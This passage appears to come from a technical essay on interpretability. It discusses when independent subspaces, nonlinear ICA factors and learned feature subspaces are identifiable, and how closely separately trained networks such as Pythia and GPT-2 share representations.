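Training on one GPT-2 layer takes about two hours on a single H100 processor, so researchers could easily repeat it. They could then match the subspaces from different runs and measure the principal angles between them. For two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space, the average squared cosine of these angles is 64/768, or about 0.08. The average for matched subspaces would have to be far higher for them to count as stable.

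They could also test individual boundaries with an idea from *Least Dependent Component Analysis Based on Mutual Information*. Stögbauer, Kraskov and colleagues judge the reliability of a component by remixing it with another and measuring how much their mutual information rises. If remixing two of the subspaces for recent tokens barely raises their mutual information, the boundary between them is largely arbitrary.

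### Why independent subspaces need not be perpendicular

Another limitation of NDM is that its subspaces are always perpendicular, because it only rotates the raw activations. The subspaces that ISA identifies are perpendicular only after whitening. Better optimisation and repeated runs wouldn't remove this limitation.

To see why, write x = As and give the sources unit variance. The covariance matrix of x is then C = AAᵀ, which means that AᵀC⁻¹A = I. For any two columns aᵢ and aⱼ of A that belong to different groups,

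aᵢᵀC⁻¹aⱼ = 0

The columns are thus orthogonal under the inverse covariance, but their ordinary dot product aᵢᵀaⱼ can have any value.

Take two independent sources with columns a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.6, 0.8). The covariance and its inverse are

C = [[1.36, 0.48], [0.48, 0.64]],  C⁻¹ = [[1, −0.75], [−0.75, 2.125]]

Then a₁ᵀC⁻¹a₂ = 0.6 − 0.75 · 0.8 = 0, although the ordinary dot product is 0.6 and the angle between the columns is 53 degrees.

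No rotation of the raw data recovers both sources. An axis that isolates s₁ from s₂ must be perpendicular to a₂, so it points along (0.8, −0.6). The other axis then points along (0.6, 0.8), where the coordinate is 0.6s₁ + s₂. If we choose the axes to isolate s₂ instead, the other coordinate is s₁ + 0.6s₂. The PCA axes give uncorrelated coordinates, but these are multiples of s₁ + s₂ and s₂ − s₁, so PCA recovers neither source.

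If the sources are uniform, the first two choices each have a total correlation of 0.43 bits, the lowest of any rotation. PCA is a local minimum at 0.44 bits. The search for the least dependent rotation therefore has two equally good answers, each of which recovers only one source, even though the data have a unique ISA solution. The neighbour distance has the same problem, because in one dimension the mean distance to the nearest of many points is proportional to the width of the distribution, and the sum of the two widths is smallest at the same two rotations.

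If we whiten the data first, a rotation can recover both sources. Stögbauer and colleagues use this approach but note that it is justified only if the sources are truly independent. When some dependence remains, the least dependent components may be correlated, and a rotation of whitened data cannot recover them. Researchers who analyse real activations must therefore choose between requiring perpendicular subspaces, requiring uncorrelated ones, and searching over all invertible matrices, which is slower.

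Huang and Hahn expect perpendicular subspaces because any overlap between the directions of two features that are often active together causes errors, so training should push the directions apart. When the independent subspaces are perpendicular, as in their toy networks, NDM and ISA can agree. But this argument gives little reason to expect perpendicular directions for features that are rarely active together. Huang and Hahn say their assumption of strong orthogonality may be one reason they couldn't interpret some subspaces.

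Superposition is a problem for both methods. Three groups that need five dimensions each can't have separate blocks in a 12-dimensional activation, so the ISA model doesn't cover them, and whitening doesn't help. NDM also assigns each dimension to only one block. With a starting size of 32, it can return at most 24 subspaces for a GPT-2 layer. If the layer represents more multi-dimensional features than that, some have to share a subspace.

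## Can subspaces be identified when the mixing is nonlinear?

The uniqueness theorems for ICA and ISA assume a linear mixture, x = As. If the mixing can be any smooth invertible function, x = f(s), independence no longer determines the sources, even with unlimited data. *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvarinen and Pajunen, 1999) showed that there are always infinitely many solutions in this case. Uniqueness then requires more information about the inputs or restrictions on f. Several theorems use such assumptions to identify whole groups of sources, but their guarantees are weaker than in the linear case.

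### Map to a Gaussian, rotate, map back

Take two independent sources with continuous distributions. Let Fᵢ(sᵢ) be the probability that source i lies below sᵢ, and let Φ be the same function for a standard Gaussian. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, describe a way to construct a second pair of sources:

1. Replace each source by zᵢ = Φ⁻¹(Fᵢ(sᵢ)). A value at the 90th percentile of the source becomes 1.28, the 90th percentile of the Gaussian. Both zᵢ are now standard Gaussians, and they are still independent because each depends on only one source.
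2. Rotate (z₁, z₂) by any angle. The cloud is round, so the new coordinates z₁′ and z₂′ are also independent standard Gaussians, but each depends on both sources.
3. Map back with sᵢ′ = Fᵢ⁻¹(Φ(zᵢ′)). The results have the same distributions as the original sources. They remain independent because this step treats each coordinate separately.

For example, suppose both sources are uniform between 0 and 1, and we rotate by 45 degrees. The source values (0.9, 0.5) become (0.82, 0.82), while (0.9, 0.9) becomes (0.50, 0.97). Raising only the second source changes both new coordinates.

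If a is the combined map, so that s′ = a(s), then

x = f(s) = f(a⁻¹(s′))

The new sources with the mixing function f∘a⁻¹ therefore produce the same data points as the old sources with f, so no test on the data can distinguish the two descriptions. Linear ICA avoids this problem because a linear map can't turn a square cloud of points into a round one. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) points out that non-Gaussianity no longer helps identify the sources once a function applied to each source separately can make that source Gaussian.

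The construction needs continuous sources, but discrete sources can be ambiguous too. We can describe two fair coin flips by the result of each, or by the first result and whether the two agree. Both descriptions use two independent fair bits.

### Independent coordinates always exist

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka (2023), in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Principled Disentanglement in Unsupervised Deep Learning*, trace a related construction to work by Darmois in the 1950s. It starts from the data and requires no knowledge of the sources. For two observed variables, define

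y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁),  y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁)

Whatever the value of x₁, y₂ is uniform between 0 and 1, so y₁ and y₂ are independent. The same construction works for any number of variables with a joint density.

Since y₁ depends only on x₁, the first observed variable would always count as a source, which Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka call "absurd". If x₁ is really s₁ + s₂, for example, the recipe returns a relabelled version of that sum as a source. Reordering the variables gives a different answer, and *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) notes that applying a linear transformation first gives yet another. In the smallest GPT-2, any of the 768 activation coordinates could come first. The recipe produces independent coordinates even if the true sources are dependent, so finding such coordinates with a flexible network doesn't show that they mean anything.

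Allowing curved changes of coordinates also affects the definition of a subspace. Darmois's recipe can then split any continuous group with more than one dimension into independent coordinates, so no such group is irreducible. For example, a plane with a rotationally symmetric distribution separates into length and angle, although no linear map can split it unless the distribution is Gaussian. The recipe can also turn each of several groups into independent Gaussians. We can then rotate coordinates from different groups into each other and map each group back to its original distribution, so nonlinear ISA without further assumptions is as ambiguous as nonlinear ICA.

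Deep learning researchers met the same problem when they tried to learn "disentangled" representations, in which each coordinate captures one factor, such as an object's colour or position. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that any set of independent continuous factors has infinitely many entangled alternatives with the same distribution, in which every new factor depends on every old one. A method that uses only the data therefore can't determine which set is the true one.

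Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets with known factors, using six methods, six regularisation strengths and 50 random seeds. The seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without labels. These results fit the theorem but don't prove that non-uniqueness caused the variation, since poor optimisation could also have contributed. The theorem also concerns arbitrary data, and Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that real data may have structure that a suitable method could exploit.

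### Using classes or time

One kind of extra information is an observed variable u, such as a class label or a time segment, that changes the sources' distributions. A rotation that keeps the sources independent in one class may then make them dependent in another.

Suppose two sources are independent Gaussians with variance 1 in class A. A 45-degree rotation leaves them independent. If their variances in class B are 1 and 4, the same rotation gives the new coordinates a covariance of 1.5, so we can rule out the rotation. But if only the means differ between the classes, the rotated coordinates are independent in both, so the second class doesn't help us rule it out.

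Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, turn this idea into a theorem. They assume that

- the sources are independent once we know u;
- f never maps two different source vectors to the same point, although the observation may include independent noise;
- each source's density, given u, belongs to an exponential family, a class that includes the Gaussians, with k quantities that depend on u;
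- u has at least nk + 1 values for n sources, and these values change the distributions in sufficiently different ways.

If k is at least 2 and mild smoothness conditions hold, the theorem guarantees that the sources can be recovered up to their order and an invertible function applied to each one separately. Ten Gaussian sources whose means and variances both vary have k = 2, so the theorem requires at least 21 classes. If k is 1, the result holds only for some families of distributions. For Gaussians whose means alone vary, Khemakhem and colleagues prove that the recovered sources can still be mixtures of the true ones.

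Khemakhem and colleagues tested the theory on five artificial sources with 40 time segments of 1,000 samples each. The sources their method recovered had a mean correlation above 0.95 with the true ones, while a standard variational autoencoder (a network that learns to generate data from a short random code) and two variants failed. The published paper also claimed that the theorem covers discrete observations, but they later found an error in the proof and withdrew the claim. The theorem therefore doesn't cover text, which consists of discrete tokens, although their experiments suggest identification is possible for discrete data.

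*Nonlinear ISA with Auxiliary Variables for Learning Speech Representations* (Setlur, Poczos and Black, 2020) extends the approach to n groups of d sources each. The groups must be independent given u, but sources within a group may depend on each other. Under the paper's theorem, if u has 2·n·d + 1 values with sufficiently varied effects, the groups can be identified up to their order and an invertible map within each group. Ten planes would therefore need 41 values. The paper gives only a proof sketch. Its condition on u also rules out groups that split into conditionally independent coordinates. Without that restriction, four conditionally independent sources could again be paired in three equally good ways.

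Their method trains a classifier to distinguish real pairs of x and u from shuffled ones. The classifier must add up a separate score for each block of coordinates, which encourages the blocks to match the groups. Setlur and colleagues apply this to the hidden states of a speech network, with time as u, and test the resulting representation on speaker verification and phoneme recognition. These tasks measure how useful the representation is, so good performance wouldn't establish that the blocks match the true sources.

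Zheng and Zhang prove a version for irreducible groups of different sizes. If the groups that change with u have n_D dimensions in total, u must take 2n_D + 1 values, which is again 41 for ten planes. The theorem identifies these groups up to their order and an invertible map within each. It also allows one-dimensional sources that u doesn't affect. It identifies the groups from their changes with u and uses a sparsity condition only for the one-dimensional sources.

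For language, u might again be the topic. The groups could then be dependent because of the topic, but they would have to be independent within any one topic.

### Using pairs that share something

A second approach uses two versions of each input. In computer vision, researchers often crop or recolour an image and train a network to give both versions similar representations. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) divides the sources into content c, which is the same in both versions, and style, which can change. Content and style may depend on each other, and so may the sources within each.

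The paper calls c block-identified if the learned representation ĉ satisfies

ĉ = h(c)

for some invertible function h. This means that ĉ contains all the information in c and nothing else. The theorems need a smooth, invertible f, a density that is positive almost everywhere, a known number of content dimensions, and a positive probability that each style variable changes. An invertible network that makes the first n_c coordinates of its output equal across every pair then block-identifies the n_c content variables. If the network isn't invertible, it must also maximise the entropy of its output. Otherwise it could satisfy the equality by giving every input the same output.

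In a simulation with five content and five style variables, the learned block explained 98 to 100% of the variance in content. When all the variables were independent, it explained only 6 to 7% of the variance in style. This rose to 37% when the variables within each block depended on each other, and to 80% when style also depended on content. In that last case, content alone predicts much of style, so the 80% doesn't necessarily mean that the block contained style itself.

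Results on rendered images were less consistent. With small crops alone, the representation captured the background colour perfectly, but a classifier scored only 0.14 on the object's class, which is chance for seven classes. Adding colour distortion raised the score to 1.00. With crops alone, the network apparently relied on background colour and not on the other features the two versions shared. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also note that it is hard to design image changes that leave only specific factors unchanged.

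These theorems identify what the two examples in a pair have in common. If we pair a sentence with a copy that replaces Monday with Friday, the shared block contains the rest of the sentence, not the day. To isolate the day, we would need pairs of otherwise unrelated sentences that mention the same weekday. Even then, the theorem assumes continuous variables, so it wouldn't strictly apply to weekdays, which are discrete.

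### Restricting how the sources act

The remaining theorems restrict f itself. Gresele and colleagues propose that small changes in different sources should move x in perpendicular directions, which excludes many of the known counterexamples. Zheng and Zhang instead assume that each source affects only some of the observed variables. For every source, there must be a set of observed variables that have only that source in common. For example, this condition holds for s₁ if x₁ depends only on s₁ and s₂, and x₂ depends only on s₁ and s₃.

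The theorem identifies every source, up to order and an invertible function of that source alone, if the sources are independent, the learned mixing function has no more connections than the true one, and some technical conditions hold. It doesn't need u. Mixing two sources usually adds connections, so the sparsity requirement excludes rotations that independence allows. In simulations with random connections, the condition rarely held for every source when there were as many observed variables as sources, but almost always did when there were many more.

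Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, drop statistical independence altogether and define groups only by how they act on the observations. Their factors may have several dimensions and may depend on each other, as when computers tend to appear in pictures with desks. But each factor must be able to vary by itself, at least slightly, from any point. They propose four criteria:

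| Type | Requirement | Example in images |
|---|---|---|
| D | Different factors affect disjoint sets of observed variables | Objects that never affect the same pixel |
| M | The affected sets may overlap, but none contains another | Some partial occlusion or shadows |
| S | Any change of coordinates that mixes factors increases the number of non-zero effects | Objects that share few pixels |
| Hₙ | All nth derivatives that mix two factors are zero; for n = 2, their contributions simply add | Semi-transparent objects whose colours add exactly |

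For each criterion, the true factors must be irreducible in the matching sense, and the learned factors must satisfy the same criterion. The factors are then identifiable, at least locally, up to order and an invertible map within each one. Types M and Hₙ need further technical conditions. Type S is hard to optimise directly, so Matthes and colleagues tested a substitute that adds a penalty when an observed variable depends on several factors. It worked when the factors shared few observed variables, but training reached poor solutions more often as they shared more.

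The additive case, H₂, comes closest to the usual picture of activations. Suppose two continuous properties α and β each trace a ring, and the activation is their sum:

x = r₁(α) + r₂(β)

If the rings lie in separate planes, the conditions hold, so any other additive description with two one-dimensional factors must also separate α from β. Write it as x = q₁(α) + q₂(β), after expressing its coordinates in terms of α and β. Then

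r₁(α) − q₁(α) = q₂(β) − r₂(β)

The left side depends only on α and the right side only on β, so both are constant. The two descriptions agree on each ring up to a shift, so they also agree on the plane it spans. This argument does not assume statistical independence.

The theorem can't identify straight features. A linear map is additive in every coordinate system, so additivity can't favour one split over another. Each factor must instead be curved, with a second derivative that lies outside the span of the first derivatives and the other factors' second derivatives. K curved one-dimensional factors therefore need at least 2K dimensions, so the theorem can cover at most 384 of them in GPT-2's 768-dimensional activations and can't cover superposition. If weekdays are seven separate states, as Gupta and colleagues suggest, the theorem doesn't apply to them either, because they lack the derivatives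 it requires.

### What a curved map leaves intact

Linear ISA recovers the coordinates of a group as Ls₁, where L is an invertible matrix. The nonlinear theorems guarantee only h(s₁), where h can be curved. Both preserve the information in the group and keep it separate from the other groups, but h can change much more:

- **Distances.** Whitening reduces L to a rotation or reflection, which preserves distances. It can't do the same for h. A temperature may come back as its cube, for example, which preserves the order of temperatures but not the spacing.
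- **Linear readout.** If a linear classifier can separate two sets of points in s₁, another can separate them in Ls₁. This may fail in h(s₁), although a sufficiently flexible classifier would still succeed.
- **Order on a ring.** A continuous ring remains a closed loop, and its points keep their order, possibly reversed. But a smooth invertible map of the plane can rearrange seven separate points in any order. It could put Saturday and Sunday on opposite sides of the ring, where no straight line separates the weekend from the other days.

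Nonlinear mixing also changes what "subspace" means. In the linear model, changing s₁ always moves x within the same set of directions, A₁. In a nonlinear model, the directions can depend on the values of all the sources. If x = (s₁ cos s₂, s₁ sin s₂), increasing s₁ moves x to the right when s₂ is 0 and upwards when s₂ is 90 degrees. The theorem can identify s₁ as a block of its own, but no single steering vector increases s₁ everywhere.

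In practice, h may be closer to linear than the theorem guarantees. In the hardest simulation by von Kügelgen and colleagues, a linear regression on the learned block still explained 98% of the variance in the true content.

### The world's factors and the network's activations

Researchers use these theorems for two tasks. The first is to recover the factors that produced the data, such as the objects in a scene. Here s describes the world, x is an image or a text, and f is the unknown process that produced x from s. The second is to split the activations of a trained network. If r is the function the network computes up to some layer, the activation is r(x) = r(f(s)). Interpretability researchers usually assume that this activation is a sum of linear feature contributions, but those features need not be the factors in s.

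| Assumption | For recovering the world's factors | For splitting activations |
|---|---|---|
| Linear mixing of independent groups | Images and text rarely fit | Fits if features add linearly and there is no superposition |
| Classes or time | Needs labels that change the factors' distributions | Topic or language could serve as labels |
| Paired inputs | Fits edited images or two recordings of one event | Fits activations from prompts that share one property |
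| Sparse effects (including types D, M and S) | Natural for objects and pixels | Needs meaningful activation coordinates |
| Additive effects (H₂) | Fails with most occlusion and shadows | Fits sums of curved features |

Sparse effects are a doubtful assumption for activations because sparsity depends on the choice of coordinate axes. Rotating activation space can make a sparse pattern of effects dense, and in many parts of a transformer the axes may have no special meaning. Additivity doesn't depend on the axes, since a sum remains a sum after any linear change of activation coordinates.

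The impossibility result doesn't invalidate linear ISA on activations, because ISA allows only linear mixing. But its uniqueness guarantee then depends on the assumption that the network combines features linearly. If the network combines them nonlinearly, ISA may return a unique answer that matches none of the features.

The theorems on classes and pairs can also apply to activations if we treat r∘f as the mixing function and train a second network to undo it. However, this second network can be too powerful for interpretability. If the activations retain enough information about the input, the second network can compute a factor from them even if the original network never does. Recovering the factor would then show only that the activations contain information about that property of the world. Researchers would need other evidence that the original network represents the factor separately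 or uses it.

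## Do separately trained networks contain the same subspaces?

The uniqueness theorems take one network's activations as given. If we train the same architecture again on the same data with a different random seed, we get different weights and different activations. A plane that represents the day of the week would be a more important discovery if the second network had a matching plane. (Whether an SAE trained twice on *one* network returns the same atoms is a separate question.)

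Li, Yosinski and colleagues compared separately trained image classifiers in *Convergent Learning* (2015). They gave pairs of networks the same images, correlated the neurons' activations, and looked for matches between single neurons, between one neuron and a few others, and between whole groups. Edge detectors in the early layers reappeared reliably, while more abstract features sometimes differed, according to a summary in *Agent Embeddings* (2018). Groups of neurons could also span similar subspaces in two networks even when the individual neurons did not match. Later work explains when subspaces must match and how closely they can.

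### Equal outputs force a linear match

Most language models compute their predictions from inner products. Let x(c) be the activation after the last layer for a context c, and let g(y) be the vector that the model has learned for token y. The probability that y comes next is

p(y | c) = exp(x(c)ᵀg(y)) / Σ exp(x(c)ᵀg(y′))

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. Many image classifiers have the same form, with classes instead of tokens. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two such models give equal probabilities, an invertible linear map relates their last-layer activations, provided there are enough different tokens or classes.

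The proof is short. Choose a reference token y₀. When we take logarithms and subtract, the sum cancels:

log p(y | c) − log p(y₀ | c) = x(c)ᵀ(g(y) − g(y₀))

If a second network with activations x′ and token vectors g′ gives the same probabilities, the left side is the same for both networks. Now take d other tokens, where d is the dimension of x, and make the differences g(y) − g(y₀) the columns of a matrix G. Do the same for the second network to get G′. Then

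G′ᵀx′(c) = Gᵀx(c)

and if both matrices are invertible,

x′(c) = Bx(c), with B = (G′ᵀ)⁻¹Gᵀ

B depends only on the token vectors, so it is the same for every context.

Roeder and colleagues call the invertibility requirement the diversity condition. For a d-dimensional representation, it requires at least d + 1 tokens or classes. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 dimensions and about 50,000 tokens, so it can easily meet the condition. A classifier with ten classes can meet it only if its last layer has at most nine dimensions. Equal outputs can't guarantee more than a linear match between activations, because the token vectors can compensate for any invertible linear map.

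Roeder and colleagues tested the prediction with canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the linear combinations of each network's coordinates that correlate most strongly. If the two representations are linear maps of each other, the mean correlation is 1. For networks trained on small photographs, the mean correlation rose with the amount of training data and the width of the network. They also compared each pair of four GPT-2 sizes on about 2,000 sentences, and the last layers matched better than three earlier layers. The four models differ in width and in their predictions, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them.

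### Which decompositions survive a linear map

Suppose the first network's activations fit the ISA model x = As, with irreducible groups and no Gaussian part. The second network's activations are then

x′ = Bx = (BA)s

This is an ISA model with the same sources and the mixing matrix BA. The uniqueness theorem implies that a correct ISA of the second network must find the same groups. The subspace spanned by the columns of Aᵢ in the first network corresponds to the span of the columns of BAᵢ in the second, and the two networks' coordinates for the group agree on every input up to an invertible linear map. A weekday ring in the first network would appear in the second as a ring or an ellipse.

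To compare subspaces across two separately trained networks, a researcher could run independent subspace analysis (ISA) on each network's activations. They could then take one subspace from each network and apply canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to the two sets of coordinates over the same inputs. If the subspaces match exactly, all the correlations are 1. Principal angles can't measure this match, because the axes of the two activation spaces have no relation to each other.

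Methods that rely on lengths or angles have no such guarantee. Take two independent sources of unit variance, and let

x = (2s₁, s₂),  B = [[1, 1], [0, 1]],  x′ = (2s₁ + s₂, s₂)

The first network stores the sources along the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The second stores them along (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. ISA finds the right pair in both networks, but PCA finds it only in the first, where the principal components lie along the sources. In the second, the covariance matrix is [[5, 1], [1, 1]], and its principal axes lie at 13 and 103 degrees, while the sources lie at 0 and 45 degrees.

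A method that returns only perpendicular subspaces, such as Huang and Hahn's NDM, can separate these sources in the first network but not in the second. Methods that look for dictionaries of low coherence have a similar problem. Coherence is the largest absolute cosine between two atoms of a dictionary, and for the two source directions it rises from 0 in the first network to 0.71 in the second. If B stretches one direction three times as much as another, it can map two perpendicular atoms to atoms with a cosine of 0.8.

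If the two networks' activations are related by x′ = Bx, and x = Dz for a sparse code z, then x′ = (BD)z, so the same sparse code describes both networks. But SAEs rarely reconstruct activations perfectly, and an error of x − x̂ in the first network becomes B(x − x̂) in the second. The training objective then penalises the same errors differently, so an SAE trained on the second network may learn a dictionary other than BD.

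Whitening both networks reduces B to a rotation or reflection, which preserves perpendicular partitions and coherence. PCA can't distinguish directions after whitening, because they all have the same variance. Whitening also scales up low-variance directions, where much of the variation may be noise. This noise can produce misleadingly high correlations in CCA, so Roeder and colleagues first reduced each GPT-2 layer to between 16 and 768 principal components. But the leading components of x′ need not correspond to those of x, so even two networks that are exact linear maps of each other could score below 1 after this reduction.

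### Directions that the output ignores

The diversity condition fails if some directions in activation space have no effect on the output. Suppose x has three coordinates, but all the differences g(y) − g(y₀) lie in the plane of the first two. The third coordinate then never affects the output probabilities. A second network with the same outputs could store anything in that coordinate, or omit it.

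Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) proved in *All or None* that two next-token predictors, even with different widths, give equal probabilities exactly when an invertible linear map relates the parts of their activations that affect the output and a matching map relates their token vectors. The parts that affect the output then have the same dimension in both networks. The remaining parts can differ in any way, even nonlinearly, so a feature subspace within them may have no counterpart in the other network.

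This theorem helps to explain why researchers find the same linear patterns in many language models. For example, the difference between the token vectors for "easy" and "easiest" may be parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Apart from directions that the output ignores, the two differences are parallel exactly when

log [p(easy | c) / p(easiest | c)] = β · log [p(lucky | c) / p(luckiest | c)]

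for some non-zero constant β and every context c. This condition involves only probabilities, so it holds either in all models with the same outputs or in none.

A second pattern concerns questions about the text. Suppose we append the question q = "Is the text written in English?" to any context c, and the new activation is always x(cq) = Rx(c) + r, with a fixed matrix R and vector r. A linear probe on x(c) can then predict the model's answer before the question appears. If x′ = Bx, then

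x′(cq) = (BRB⁻¹)x′(c) + Br

so the second network has the same property with a different matrix. Marconato and colleagues prove that this also holds without the diversity condition, as long as the property concerns the parts of the activations that affect the output.

Their theorem doesn't explain why parallel word pairs are often visible in plots of the leading principal components. Large variation in the ignored directions would dominate those components and hide the pattern, so this variation must be small in the plotted models. Marconato and colleagues suggest that these models may satisfy the diversity condition, or that the architecture or training algorithm may favour some of the equivalent solutions over others. They leave open whether all equivalent models also share circular features, such as the weekday ring. Under the diversity condition, the models do share them in the last layer,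 though the linear map between models can stretch a circle into an ellipse.

### Nearly equal outputs are not enough

*Challenges in Explaining Representational Similarity Through Identifiability* points out that, in practice, two trained models rarely give exactly the same probabilities. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that two models can have nearly equal probabilities, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, without having nearly matching activations. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio between the two models' probabilities, weighted by the first model's probabilities.

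A small version of their construction has four equally common classes in a plane. Each input's activation is a vector of length one that points in the direction of its class, and the class vector g(y) points the same way with length ρ. In the first network, the classes A, B, C and D lie in that order around a circle, 90 degrees apart. In the second, the order is A, C, B, D. Both networks give the correct class the probability

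e^ρ / (e^ρ + 2 + e^(−ρ))

which is 0.9999 for ρ = 10. They disagree only about the tiny probabilities of the wrong classes, so the KL divergence is just 0.0005. As ρ grows, the divergence tends to zero, but the activations don't move.

No linear map turns one arrangement into the other. In the first network, A and C are opposite each other, so their activations add up to zero. A linear map would keep that sum at zero, but in the second network A and C are neighbours, so their sum isn't zero. ISA also finds different independent coordinates in the two networks. In the first, one coordinate separates A and B from C and D, and another separates A and D from B and C. In the second, ISA finds a coordinate that separates A and C from B and D instead of the first one.

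Nielsen and colleagues also show that two models with such different representations can both come arbitrarily close to a perfect score on the training data. They found real image classifiers that performed similarly well but had substantially different representations.

The KL divergence misses the difference because it gives little weight to unlikely outcomes. For an input of class A, the first network's log-probability for B is 10 higher than for C, while the second network's is 10 lower. Nielsen and colleagues therefore define another distance, based on how differences between log-probabilities vary across inputs and labels. If this distance between two models is at most ε, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most 2dε. In experiments on synthetic data, wider networks were closer by this measure and had more similar representations. Two language models are therefore guaranteed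 to have matching subspaces only if their log-probabilities are similar for unlikely next tokens as well as likely ones.

### Earlier layers

Interpretability researchers mostly study activations from earlier layers, where the proof of linear identifiability fails because the layers after them are nonlinear. In 2023, Hyvärinen and colleagues still described extending identifiability results to intermediate layers as a possible direction for research. Nelson and colleagues, who distinguish statistical from structural identifiability, have since proved an identifiability result for intermediate layers.

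Let x and x′ be the activations of two networks at the same intermediate layer, and let ψ and ψ′ be the functions that the later layers compute. If the outputs are equal, then ψ(x) = ψ′(x′), so

x′ = ψ′⁻¹(ψ(x))

Suppose that neither ψ nor ψ′ stretches or shrinks small distances by more than a factor of 1 + L. The combined map then changes distances by a factor of at most (1 + L)². If L is small, this map nearly preserves distances, and a theorem from geometry guarantees that it is close to a rigid map, which combines a rotation or reflection with a shift. The largest error is at most

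ε = c · √(2L + L²) · Δ

where Δ is the largest distance between two activations and c depends only on the number of dimensions.

A rigid match is stronger than a linear one, because rigid maps also preserve principal components, perpendicular partitions and coherence. But the guarantee is very loose. In three dimensions, c is about 18.8, so ε is smaller than Δ, the size of the whole cloud of activations, only if L is below 0.0014, which means the later layers can change small distances by at most 0.14%. In higher dimensions, c is no smaller. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition on L is hard to test in practice, but point out that common techniques, such as weight decay and residual connections, push networks towards preserving distances.

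The theorem also requires ψ to be invertible, which it is not if the network discards information in its later layers. The activations must also fill a convex region, and seven separate weekday states do not.

Language models raise two further difficulties. The proof requires equal outputs, but the last layer of a language model is identifiable only up to the linear map B. Either B must nearly preserve distances as well, or the condition on L must cover the whole calculation up to the log-probabilities. The later layers also use activations from other positions in the text, so x must include the activations at all positions. A rigid map of this longer vector could mix positions, and then it would not match subspaces at a single position.

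### How closely real networks match

Nelson and colleagues first tested their theorem on 60 pairs of small autoencoders, which compress each image of a handwritten digit into two numbers and then reconstruct it with a decoder. They excluded 11 pairs that had converged poorly. The better the decoders preserved distances, the more closely a rigid transformation could align the two networks' codes, as the theorem predicted.

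They then compared larger, existing networks with the same architecture and training data, using four alignments. The simplest only reorders the coordinates and flips their signs. The second does the same to the components found by running ICA on each network separately. The third is the best rigid map with an overall change of scale, and the fourth is the best linear map. The errors below are average distances between aligned activations, divided by the largest distance between any two activations.

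| Networks | Reordering only | ICA, then reordering | Rigid map | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, a language model | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| Masked autoencoders, one pair | 0.197 | 0.145 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| Masked autoencoders, another pair | 0.218 | 0.175 | 0.104 | 0.048 |
| ResNet-18, an image classifier | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

(Masked autoencoders learn to fill in hidden parts of an image. One of the two pairs consists of models of different sizes.)

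ICA achieves between 25% and 59% of the rigid map's improvement over simple reordering, which is impressive for a method that chooses each network's axes without information about the other network. But most of the error remains. For Pythia, ICA reduces it by only 8%, from 0.219 to 0.202.

Nelson and colleagues describe the linear match between the Pythia models as excellent, but its error is about three times the error for the masked autoencoders. That error may be larger than it looks, because a few outlying activations can make the largest distance much greater than a typical one. The Pythia activations come from the last hidden layer, where linear identifiability applies, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem about earlier layers in a language model. The researchers also measured all the errors on the networks' training data, which may make the fitted maps look better than they would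 on new data.

These averages are also weak evidence about any particular subspace, because the directions with the most variance dominate them. A weekday plane with 1% of the variance could match perfectly or not at all without changing the error much.

Multi-dimensional features may be one reason ICA falls short. Nelson and colleagues prove that if two representations nearly match up to a linear map, whitening and ICA make them nearly match up to order and sign. The proof requires a clear best choice of axes, but not independent components. The error bound is inversely proportional to μ, which measures how sharply the ICA score falls as we rotate away from the best axes. For an ideal weekday ring and a score based on kurtosis, μ is zero, so ICA could choose different axes in two networks that share the same plane. Nelson and colleagues compare only single components. Comparing groups of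 components, as Li and colleagues did with neurons, would show how much of the remaining error comes from such planes.

### Whether the shared axes are the right ones

Nelson and colleagues need further assumptions to guarantee that a shared split is also the correct one. The true factors behind the data must be independent and non-Gaussian, the process that turns them into data must nearly preserve distances, and the autoencoder must reconstruct its inputs perfectly. Under these assumptions, an autoencoder followed by ICA nearly recovers the factors.

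Nelson and colleagues tested this on four image datasets with known factors. One score, modularity, measures how far each learned coordinate encodes only one factor. ICA raised its average from 0.39 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the best of three specialised methods. On photographs of a real robot arm, however, one of those methods scored 0.51 and ICA only 0.44. They used the known factors to choose the training settings, so these results show the method at its best. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) shows that several standard measures of identifiability are valid only under specific conditions on the data and the network, so scores of this kind also need careful interpretation.

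Nelson and colleagues also applied ICA to a large masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells, where the true factors are unknown. They trained classifiers to recognise cells in which a particular gene had been altered, and tested them on experimental plates not used in training. The score was the probability that a classifier ranks a random altered sample above a random unaltered one. For the gene EIF3H, it was 0.682 with the original activations, 0.724 after whitening, and 0.749 after whitening and ICA. A random rotation of the whitened activations gave 0.725. ICA scored highest for all six genes, although its advantage over whitening alone was at most 0.025. The rotated versions contain the same information, but the classifiers use decision trees, which split the data on one coordinate at a time. They therefore perform better when a single axis carries the relevant biological difference.

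## When is a sparse dictionary of features unique?

Dictionary learning assumes sparsity instead of independence, which lets it identify features in superposition. Linear ISA can't do this because it needs at least one dimension per source. The dictionary model is x = Dz, where D has m atoms in N dimensions, m can be much larger than N, and the code z has at most k non-zero entries.

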